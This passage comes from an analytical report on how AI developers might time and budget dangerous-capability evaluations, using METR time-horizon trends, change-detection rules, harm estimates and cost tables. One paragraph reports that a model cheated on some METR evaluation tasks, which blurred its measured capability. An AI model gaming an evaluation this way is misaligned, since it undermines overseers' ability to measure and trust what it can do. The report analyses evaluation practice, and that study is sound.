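The weighted score works well only when the budget is close to full. With less money, it crosses the threshold late or, increasingly often, never, because the evaluators have dropped the tasks worth the most points. Even large cuts barely degrade the logistic estimate, because it can use performance on the remaining tasks to estimate performance on the missing ones.

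This is a good reason to record how hard each task is instead of only counting successes. But the simulation favors the logistic method, because its models' success rates were set to follow a logistic curve. Real tasks are less regular. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks and found that their difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human work. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

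### A faster and less measurable trend

The seven-month trend is now out of date. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's internal progress. METR put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can't check this estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

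*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that measurement has become harder at the same time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Metavert also describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. Depending on how cheating is counted, the model was either far from Bova's threshold of 291 hours or close to it.

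The trend is easier to establish than any model's position on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 131 days per doubling, that is about five months of progress. For the developer in the running example, being five months late would cost about $430 million if the model were dangerous.

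### Combining a series of results

A developer who tests successive models can combine the results. This matters most when each test is weak, because several mildly worrying scores together may be good evidence that something has changed.

Statisticians study this problem as quickest change detection. Observations come from one distribution until an unknown moment and from another afterwards, and the goal is to raise an alarm soon after the change but not before it. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that early quality controllers in factories looked at each measurement separately, which could make them very slow to notice small changes. Later methods accumulate evidence across measurements.

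Albert Shiryaev's rule uses the probability that the change has already happened. Before each observation, the decision maker raises this probability to allow for a change since the last observation. The probability goes from p to p + (1 − p)ρ, where ρ is the chance of a change in each interval. The decision maker then updates it on the new observation with Bayes' theorem and raises the alarm if the updated probability passes a fixed level. When each interval has the same chance of a change and the observations are otherwise independent, no other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

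Suppose the developer tests a new model every three months, with a 0.5% chance each time that the dangerous capability has appeared since the last model. It uses a weaker version of the graded score, on which harmless models average 0 and dangerous ones average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio of a score x is then e^(x − 0.5). The developer sets the alarm at a 5% probability of danger, above the action threshold of 2.5%, because another score will always follow.

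| Model | Probability of danger before the test | Score | Likelihood ratio | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.8% | −0.3 | 0.45 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 0.8 | 1.3 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 1.6 | 3.0 | 11% |

The alarm goes off at the fifth model, although no single score is remarkable. A developer who considered the fifth score alone would put the probability of danger at only 1.5%. If the capability first appeared in the third model, the alarm comes six months after that model's test.

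Developers who don't want to choose a prior for when the danger will appear can use the cumulative sum (CUSUM), as *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains. After each test, the developer adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to a running total, resets the total to zero if it becomes negative, and raises the alarm when the total passes a set level. For the five models above, the totals are 0, 0, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.3. Among rules with the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay.

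Whichever rule the developer uses, fewer false alarms mean a longer delay. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated Shiryaev's rule for a change as large as the one in this example. Reducing the probability of a false alarm from 12% to 0.6% doubled the average delay, from 7 observations to 14.

Under a standard approximation, CUSUM with an alarm level of 2 would give a false alarm about once in 39 harmless models, or once a decade. It would detect the danger about 10 months after the developer tests the first dangerous model. Raising the level to 4 would make false alarms extremely rare but increase the delay to about 22 months, by which time most of the $2 billion of harm would have occurred.

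A better test shortens the delay with much less effort. If better elicitation raised dangerous models' average score from 1 to 2, each test would provide four times as much information about the change, which would cut the delay to roughly a quarter when false alarms must be rare.

These results assume that the developer knows how dangerous and harmless models score, and that ability changes suddenly rather than gradually. Either assumption may fail for AI. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes this kind of monitoring for AI systems, but notes that users, prompts and the systems keep changing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to detect accelerations in AI progress with a simpler method, which raised many false alarms on artificial data. The paper suggests sequential methods as a possible improvement.

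### Buffers and the spacing of tests

An alert threshold gives useful notice only if its buffer covers the time until the next test, the time to run it, and the time to build safeguards. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon measurement. If a developer tests every three months, takes half a month to run each test, and needs six months to build safeguards, the buffer must be 9.5 months.

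Evaluators measure ability, so the developer has to use the pace of progress to convert the buffer into months. Bova's threshold of 291 hours is a convenient example, although nobody has shown that danger begins there.

| Time horizon doubles every | Alert threshold for 9.5 months' notice | Notice from an alert at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 114 hours | 29 months |
| 131 days | 63 hours | 18 months |
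| 66 days | 14 hours | 9 months |

If progress has doubled in speed since METR's January estimate, a buffer that was generous on the 2025 trend is too short, and an alert at 63 hours would give less than five months' notice. METR's tasks also can't reliably measure the two higher alert thresholds. A cautious developer would set the alert at 16 hours or less and accept that it might come more than a year before it was needed.

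The spacing of tests involves a similar trade-off. Suppose a developer has one model in use, keeps updating it, and thinks there is a 2% chance each year that it will become dangerous. Each test costs $2 million and has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million false alarm, so it costs about $7 million in all. If the developer tests every m months, a new danger waits m/2 months on average for the first test. Misses add another m/4 months. The yearly cost in millions of dollars is then about:

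84/m + 1.25m

Testing every eight months costs the developer least, about $20 million. Testing once a year costs only slightly more, but testing every month costs about $85 million, mostly because of false alarms. If the yearly chance of danger were 10%, the best interval would be just under four months. The calculation assumes that a test that misses the danger once may catch it the next time. If the evaluators keep failing to bring out the same ability, testing more often won't help.

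An assessment schedule based on ability is safer than one based only on the calendar because the pace of progress changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in a version since replaced, combined the two by calling for a new full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of improvements in elicitation.

### Forecasts and sudden jumps

Forecasts can give notice before a dangerous model exists. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used the trend in time horizons to estimate the most OpenAI's models might be able to do within six months, then assessed whether that would be enough to cause serious harm. A developer can use such a forecast as the prior for its next model's capabilities.

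The forecasts have tended to be too low. In January 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra called the software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

The most serious objection to relying on early warnings is that ability can jump suddenly. If one model is well below the alert threshold and the next is dangerous, no buffer gives any notice. Something like this may have happened in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis, estimates that the gain on a general index of ability equaled 6 to 8.6 months of earlier progress. The author read the scores off a chart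 by eye, so the figures are rough.

Suppose a model is just below the alert threshold, 9.5 months of ordinary progress away from danger, and the next model jumps ahead by the equivalent of 6 to 8.6 months. The new model would trigger the alert with only 0.9 to 3.5 months of ordinary progress left before danger, which is not enough time to prepare safeguards that take six months.

A jump that leaves no notice removes the value of the alert threshold, but the developer can still benefit from testing the dangerous model itself. If the model stays in use during the six months it takes to build the safeguards, the test keeps $18.3 million of its $26.3 million value. If the developer tests before release, it can also hold the model back.

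The developer can prepare for jumps by doing some of the work on safeguards before any signal appears. Cutting the building time from six months to two would be worth $5.3 million on average at a 2% prior, and five times as much at 10%. Preparation is therefore a better investment when danger already looks fairly likely, or when the same safeguards will protect several models.

### Acting now or waiting for more data

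An AI developer who expects better evidence soon may want to put off the decision. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this kind of choice in 1974, using the example of whether to develop a natural area or preserve it. Development is irreversible, but a preserved area can still be developed later, when people know more about its value. Arrow and Fisher showed that this gives preservation an extra value, called option value or quasi-option value, even for a risk-neutral decision maker.

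Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in the same way. Suppose the developer in the running example can either publish the weights today or keep control of the model. Suppose also that the $2 million test will be available in six months and that safeguards take effect immediately.

| Choice today | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights | $40 million |
| Escalate | $50 million |
| Release with controlled access, test in six months and follow the result | $23.7 million |
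| Hold the model back, test in six months and follow the result | $15.7 million plus the cost of the delay |

If the developer compared only the first two choices, it would publish. But keeping the ability to withdraw or restrict the model saves $16.3 million, because the developer can still use the test result. Holding the model back entirely is even better if a six-month delay costs less than $8 million.

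People sometimes use the same reasoning to argue for waiting before escalating. It works only if waiting keeps the options open, and the harm a dangerous model does in the meantime is irreversible too. If the result is m months away and the model stays in use, the probability above which the developer should escalate immediately is:

43/(435 + 67m)

| Wait for the test result | Escalate now if danger is more probable than |
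|---|---|
| None | 9.9% |
| 3 months | 6.8% |
| 6 months | 5.1% |
| 12 months | 3.5% |

At a prior of 6%, the developer should wait for a result due in three months but not for one due in six. If the result is more than about 19 months away, the threshold is 2.5%, the same as with no test.

Gan finds a similar tradeoff in when to pause AI development. Safety research may be more productive later, when there are better models to study, but a later pause gives no protection against catastrophes that happen before it begins.

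The thresholds in the table assume that escalation costs the full $50 million at once, but many responses, such as usage limits, cost money only while they last. If the $50 million were spread evenly over 24 months, escalation would cost about $2.1 million a month and prevent $83 million of harm a month if the model were dangerous. The developer should then escalate while waiting for the test result whenever the probability of danger is above 2.5%, however soon the result is due. It should lift the restrictions if the result brings the probability below that threshold.

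## Estimating the harm and the cost of acting

The action threshold p* is C divided by B, so an error in either number passes straight into the threshold. The developer in the running example simply knows both numbers. A real developer has to estimate them, and published estimates of the harm vary enormously. With C fixed at $50 million and a prior of 2%, the consequences are:

| Harm prevented (B) | Action threshold (p*) | Best choice without a test | Value of the test (EVSI) |
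|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 25% | Release | 0 |
| $2 billion | 2.5% | Release | $26.3 million |
| $20 billion | 0.25% | Escalate | 0 |
| $2 trillion | 0.0025% | Escalate | 0 |

The test has value only when B is between about $360 million and $11 billion, because outside that range neither result would change the decision. A developer therefore needs a rough estimate of B to tell whether the test is worth buying.

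### From attackers to losses

A risk model breaks the path to harm into steps and estimates each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The difference between the results with and without AI is the harm that AI adds.

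An invented example shows how this could produce the $2 billion:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 150 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 7.5% |
| Loss per success | $5 million | $7.5 million |
| Expected loss per year | $250 million | $1,266 million |

Raising each factor by half raises the yearly loss fivefold. The model adds about $1 billion of harm a year, or $2 billion over two years of use. B equals that $2 billion if escalation would keep the model away from criminals completely.

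Errors in the factors compound in the same way when multiplied. If each factor rose by 20% instead of 50%, B would be about $540 million and p* would be 9%. If each factor doubled, B would be $7.5 billion and p* would be 0.7%.

Murray and colleagues got their numbers by linking the factors to benchmark scores. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if an AI model could solve a given benchmark task, then discussed their differences and estimated again. This took 50 estimates per expert for one kind of attack, so for the full set the team used the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five different experts.

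The results suggest that the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, AI appeared to make attackers less effective, but Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original data. For ransomware against smaller companies, where estimates from people and simulated experts can be compared, people expected much larger increases in losses, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

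Forecasts for cybercrime as a whole are less detailed but closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert expected Americans to report $70 billion of losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. The $24 billion difference covers every AI model in use, so one developer's escalation could prevent only part of it.

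### Epidemics

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the most detailed public estimate for biological weapons. It covers only attacks by individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti estimated how many people have the education and money to try, how many could make a virus, how many of those would get past practical obstacles, and how many would want to attack. These estimates draw on past cases, interviews, surveys and comparisons with other fields.

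The AI scenario assumes that AI gives competent help with planning and raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. It also assumes no new safeguards.

| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who could make the virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| People worldwide who could do it in practice | 89,000 | 981,000 |
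| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of such an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths if one occurs | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The totals come from simulations over wide ranges, so multiplying the rows doesn't give exactly the same numbers. The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to attempt an attack than biologists with doctorates.

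At $8.75 million per life, a figure the US government uses, the 12,000 additional deaths amount to about $100 billion a year. Righetti gives a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. If escalation could prevent one year of that harm, p* would be 0.05%, with a range from 0.5% to 0.005%. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave a somewhat lower median of 8,000 deaths a year with the AI. They had already seen Righetti's estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be.

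B depends on how much harm escalation prevents, and few studies estimate that directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey that does. In it, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The higher estimate fell to 0.4% if the models were also protected against misuse and screening of DNA orders was compulsory.

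The safeguards therefore remove 0.85 percentage points of risk. If we count only the first 100,000 deaths and use Righetti's figure per life, they prevent at least $7.4 billion of harm a year. But this is the combined effect of safeguards at every AI company and a law that binds DNA suppliers. A single developer's B would be smaller, especially if attackers could use a rival's model instead.

The conditional forecasts may also be unreliable. The same experts said the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect that before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. When Parry and colleagues surveyed a different group later that year, the median forecast for a similar event was still 0.3%. Either the second group saw the danger very differently, or people raise their estimates less than they predict they will when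 the evidence arrives.

### A risk to everyone

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much of its income a society should devote to preventing human extinction. If s is the share of income spent, the best choice satisfies:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious value, along with a 1% risk of extinction over the next two decades. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, and the average American consumes $56,000 a year, so a life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or about 1.8% of GDP.

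Jones's full model gives higher figures. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, half of it is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year, even if future generations are given no weight. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that the best amount averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP across 10 million simulations with different assumptions. In about a third of them, it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending did too little to reduce it.

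Those zeros matter for a developer too, because B measures only the harm that escalation prevents, however large the danger is. But when everyone is at risk, even a tiny reduction in risk is worth a lot. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. If escalating for a dangerous model lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, B would be $3.4 billion, more than in the running example.

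### What escalation costs

Good estimates of C are harder to find. The revenue a developer would have earned during a delay overstates the cost, because some of it would have paid for computing and customers can usually keep using the previous model. The loss to society is the extra benefit the new model would have provided over the old one during the delay. If that benefit is worth $25 million a month, a two-month delay costs $50 million. For a very popular model, it could be worth $500 million a month. The same delay would then cost $1 billion, and with B at $2 billion, p* would be 50%.

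Safeguards can be much cheaper than delay. In a 2025 paper, Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers, which check requests and answers for dangerous content, increased the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. For a model that costs $100 million a year to run, the additional computing would cost $47 million over two years. If users made a billion requests in that time, there would be 3.8 million more refusals. At 50 cents of wasted time each, these would add $1.9 million, bringing C to about $49 million.

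An average of 50 cents may be too low, because the refusals fall mostly on people with legitimate work in sensitive fields. If one in a thousand refusals cost a biologist or a security engineer $1,000, those refusals would add another $3.8 million. However, safeguards are improving. Anthropic described a newer version in January 2026 that refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, and a lower C also lowers p*.

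Restricting access to a model harms users less when they have alternatives. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 12, 2026. A foreign company that could switch to a similar model lost little, but so did any foreign attacker who could do the same. Good substitutes reduce both B and C, so p* may hardly change.

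### What it is worth to learn the harm

A developer who is unsure of B should use its average rather than its most likely value, because expected loss rises in proportion to harm. Suppose there is a 90% chance that B is $200 million and a 10% chance that it is $18.2 billion. The average is still $2 billion, so p* is still 2.5%. A developer who used the most likely value would set p* at 25%, ten times too high.

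The value of finding out which figure is right is the EVPPI of harm. Without knowing it, the developer releases the model and expects to lose $40 million. If it learned that B was $200 million, it would still release, with an expected loss of $4 million. If it learned that B was $18.2 billion, it would escalate for $50 million. So:

EVPPI = 40 − (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 50) = $31.4 million

This is more than the $26.3 million that the capability test is worth. Once the developer knows how severe the harm would be, the test is worth nothing, because the developer would release in the mild case and escalate in the severe case whatever the result.

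No study can measure the harm exactly, though. Suppose a threat-modeling study reports severe harm 80% of the time when the harm is severe and 10% of the time when it is not, the same rates as the capability test. The study is worth $21 million alone but nothing to a developer who has already run the test, because none of its findings would change the decision based on the test result. If the study's rates improved to 95% and 5%, it would be worth $27.8 million, and the test would add nothing to it.

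This comparison leaves out that threat modeling can be reused. An estimate of how many attackers there are and how much damage they could do remains useful for later models and other developers, while a capability test applies mainly to the model being tested. Threat modeling is most useful when the plausible values of B fall on both sides of C/p, which is $2.5 billion in the running example. If the developer already knows that B is between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion, a more precise figure is worth nothing.

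Such a study would also have to improve several estimates at once. In Murray and colleagues' models, the four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty, and knowing just one would leave much of it unresolved. For example, a better count of criminal groups would not help much if nobody knew how often their attacks succeed.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

A risk threshold is the largest probability-weighted harm that a decision maker will accept. In the running example, a threshold of $50 million leads to the same decisions as p*, because p × B exceeds $50 million exactly when p exceeds 2.5%. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using such thresholds mainly to decide where capability thresholds should go. A company or regulator would:

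1. decide how much risk is acceptable
2. build models of how a capability could lead to harm
3. find the level of capability at which the risk would become unacceptable, and the safeguards that would keep it acceptable

Righetti's model can be used to turn a limit on risk into a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of 0.5 percentage points in the yearly chance of an epidemic. Righetti estimates that the AI scenario, in which graduates' success rate rises by 10 points, adds about 1 point to that chance. If risk rises in proportion to success, the capability threshold should be a 5-point rise in the success rate. Evaluators can test for that rise in a trial with volunteers, but they can't observe the chance of an epidemic.

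Righetti's range for the added risk runs from 0.1 to 10 points. The capability threshold could therefore be anywhere from a rise of half a point, which no affordable trial could detect, to a rise of 50 points.

Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions without determining them. There have been few incidents to learn from. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers. Companies also have an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different people estimate different steps, so that no one person can easily bias the overall estimate. Capability tests are less uncertain than risk estimates, so Koessler and colleagues would rely mainly on the tests.

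An unreliable estimate can still justify a modest response. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough evaluations.

### Very large harms with very small probabilities

Averages become unstable when rare disasters account for most of the harm. Righetti compared several estimates of how many people an epidemic kills, and most had averages between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million reduced those averages to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

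In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman described an extreme version of this problem, using a result he called the dismal theorem. When people have limited data, they can't be sure how widely outcomes vary, so they should assume that probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse. If the harm from each further loss also grows without limit as people approach ruin, the expected harm is infinite. Cost-benefit analysis then seems to recommend giving up almost everything to reduce the risk.

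William Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the probabilities and people's preferences. Robert Pindyck pointed out the same year that the infinity disappears if there is a limit to how much a further loss can hurt. But the answer may then depend on where the analyst puts that limit.

Suppose a dangerous model does at least $200 million of harm, and harm 100 times as large is a tenth as likely. If harm can't exceed $2 trillion, the average is $20 billion and p* is 0.25%. Raising that limit to $2 quadrillion raises the average to $632 billion and lowers p* to 0.008%. No data could show which limit is right, so an analyst should at least report both results.

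Escalation costs only $50 million, so the developer can't spend an infinite amount. But an infinite B would reduce p* to zero, so the developer would have to escalate for every model and no test would have any value. This assumes that escalation is safe. If holding back a model had some tiny chance of leading to catastrophe, perhaps because the model would have helped stop a pandemic, the expected loss would be infinite whether or not the developer escalated, and the calculation would give no answer.

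### When experts dispute the prior

Experts disagree about probabilities as much as about harm. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the forecasts for a major outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after the forecasters saw the laboratory trial's results and one another's answers. In the 2026 expert survey, the median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

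Such disputes matter only if they affect the decision. In the running example, people with priors of 0.5% and 9% should both want to run the test, because both priors are inside the testing interval. But if priors range from 0.1% to 20%, someone at 0.1% would release immediately and someone at 20% would escalate immediately.

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing without settling on a single prior. Regret is how much more a choice loses than the best choice would have lost, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Including the cost of the test, the regrets are:

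| Choice | If the right prior is 0.1% | If the right prior is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | $350 million | $350 million |
| Test and follow the result | $5.4 million | $44 million | $44 million |
| Escalate | $48 million | 0 | $48 million |

The rule favors testing, whereas planning only for the worst case would mean escalating. Testing is a reasonable compromise here because it is never disastrously wrong. But the choice is sensitive to the range. If the developer extended it to 21%, testing would have the larger regret and the rule would favor escalation. Without any limits on the prior, the rule would favor escalation for every model, however harmless it seemed.

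The strongest form of the precautionary principle forbids release until the developer has shown that the model is safe. No real test can show that, so the developer could never release. In the running example, a pass still leaves a 0.45% chance of danger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, including precautions, since these carry risks too.

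A milder precaution is to add a safety margin, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends. The paper favors setting "good, not perfect" thresholds soon and erring on the side of safety. A fivefold margin would lower p* from 2.5% to 0.5%. If the original estimates were right, the developer would sometimes spend $50 million to prevent as little as $10 million of expected harm. That may be worthwhile as protection against an estimate of B that is five times too low, but it is wasteful if whoever estimated B had already added a margin.

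### Who decides what risk is acceptable

One could object that this method reduces a political question to arithmetic. The people who might die in an epidemic didn't agree to the risk, and most of them will never profit from the model. Putting a price on their lives and weighing it against the cost of delay to a company is a moral choice, regardless of the result.

Other industries' risk limits support the objection. Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Better data would not remove a difference that large, because it reflects different judgments about whom to protect and at what cost. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits for AI, and Raman and colleagues want a broad range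 of groups to help set them.

A developer that leaves out the calculation still has to make the choice. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already do so implicitly whenever they release a model. A developer who releases at a 2% chance of danger, when escalation would cost $50 million, is acting as if the preventable harm were less than $2.5 billion, a figure that others could dispute if the developer stated it.

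The calculation can also account for some political choices by using different weights. British safety law requires companies to keep reducing certain risks until the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. If that means three times the benefit, the developer should escalate whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.83%, so with a prior of 2% it would have to escalate unless it had a test.

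Some legal requirements set a fixed limit on risk. Suppose the law prohibits release without stronger safeguards if the chance of danger is above 1%. At a prior of 2%, the developer must escalate unless a test brings the probability below that limit, which happens 88.6% of the time. The law raises the test's value from $26.3 million to $36.3 million because the developer would have to escalate without it. If the legal limit were 0.4%, even a pass would leave the risk above the limit, and the test would be worth nothing.

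## How much to spend on testing and on which tests

So far the developer has mostly chosen among a few tests with fixed prices and accuracy, such as a $2 million test with 80% sensitivity. Real evaluators can usually make a test more accurate by spending more, for example by giving the model more attempts or hiring experts to draw out its abilities. The developer therefore has to decide how much to spend as well as which tests to run. The numbers added to the running example here are still illustrative.

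### The last dollar

The developer should keep spending until the last dollar adds just one dollar of EVSI. It should then check that the total EVSI exceeds the total cost, because the first few dollars may add no value.

Suppose that x million dollars buys a sensitivity of

s = 0.9 × (1 − e^(−x/3))

and that the false alarm rate stays at 10%. Sensitivity rises quickly at first, then levels off just below 90%. This is a less generous offer than the original test, since $2 million now buys a sensitivity of only 44% and 80% costs $6.6 million. EVSI is still 39s − 4.9 in millions of dollars, so wherever it is positive:

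EVSI = 30.2 − 35.1 × e^(−x/3)

Another dollar then adds 11.7 × e^(−x/3) dollars of value. That falls to one dollar when x is 3 × ln(11.7), or about 7.4.

| Budget | Sensitivity | EVSI | Value added by another dollar | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million | 11% | 0 | 0 | −$0.4 million |
| $1 million | 26% | $5.1 million | $8.40 | $4.1 million |
| $3.7 million | 64% | $20.0 million | $3.40 | $16.3 million |
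| $7.4 million | 82% | $27.2 million | $1.00 | $19.8 million |
| $14.8 million | 89% | $29.9 million | $0.08 | $15.1 million |

The developer doesn't need to know the curve precisely, because spending half or twice the best amount gives up less than $5 million of the $19.8 million.

### How the budget changes with the stakes

Better detection saves B − C whenever it catches a dangerous model that the test would otherwise have missed. The same formula for the budget therefore applies whether the developer would release or escalate without a test:

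Budget = 3 × ln(0.3 × p × (B − C)), in millions of dollars

Doubling p × (B − C) adds only about $2.1 million to the budget, because the additional money buys less and less sensitivity.

| Prior | Harm prevented (B) | Budget from the formula | EVSI | ENBS | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $2 billion | $3.2 million | $0.8 million | −$2.4 million | Release without testing |
| 1% | $2 billion | $5.3 million | $9.6 million | $4.3 million | Test |
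| 2% | $2 billion | $7.4 million | $27.2 million | $19.8 million | Test |
| 5% | $2 billion | $10.1 million | $30.0 million | $19.9 million | Test |
| 15% | $2 billion | $13.4 million | $6.0 million | −$7.4 million | Escalate without testing |
| 2% | $1 billion | $5.2 million | $9.2 million | $4.0 million | Test |
| 2% | $10 billion | $12.3 million | $21.2 million | $8.9 million | Test |
| 2% | $20 billion | $14.4 million | $1.2 million | −$13.2 million | Escalate without testing |

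A developer who skipped the final check would spend the most on testing when testing was least useful. With B at $2 billion, testing is worthwhile for priors between about 0.7% and 12%. As the prior rises past 0.7%, the best budget jumps from zero to $4.2 million, as Chade and Schlee predict.

A small testing budget can be worse than none. If the prior probability of danger is 5%, a $2 million test with 44% sensitivity has the same weakness as the poorly elicited test described earlier, because even after a pass, the probability of danger (3.2%) is too high for release. The developer should escalate whatever the result, so the $2 million is wasted.

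Spreading money evenly can cause the same problem. Suppose an evaluator has $6 million for three models, each with a 5% prior. Spending $2 million on each model buys three worthless tests, while spending all $6 million on one model buys a test worth $21.1 million.

### What evaluations cost

Long tasks for AI agents can be expensive even without human participants. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. Staff are another large cost. METR's tax filing for 2024 (ProPublica, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*) lists technical employees paid between about $145,000 and $244,000 that year.

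Public information about expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, is mostly about how long it takes. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Full red-teaming and trials with people can take several weeks.

The table turns these figures into rough costs. The pay rates, team sizes and number of attempts are assumptions.

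| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long agent tasks | 200 tasks × 10 attempts × $300 | $600,000 |
| Evaluation staff | 5 people × 2 months × $200,000 a year | $170,000 |
| Expert red-teaming | 10 experts × 4 weeks × $200 an hour | $320,000 |
| Laboratory trial as large as Hong and colleagues' | 153 people × 39 sessions × 4 hours × $30 an hour | $720,000 |
| Three weeks' delay to a release | $25 million of lost benefit a month | $17 million |

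The first four items come to about $1.8 million, not counting the laboratory, its materials or its supervisors. Three weeks of delay cost more than nine times as much. If the developer's $7.4 million test delayed the release by 24 days, the delay would cancel out the test's entire net value. Evaluators can avoid much of this cost by testing partly trained versions or working while the developer prepares the release.

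The budget should be smaller when testing delays the release. If each additional million dollars of testing postponed the release by a day, that million would cost about $1.8 million including the delay, and the best budget would be $5.6 million instead of $7.4 million.

### What the evaluators have to spend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has by far the largest known budget of any public evaluator. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year (about $89 million) and employs more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, although HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not say over how many years.

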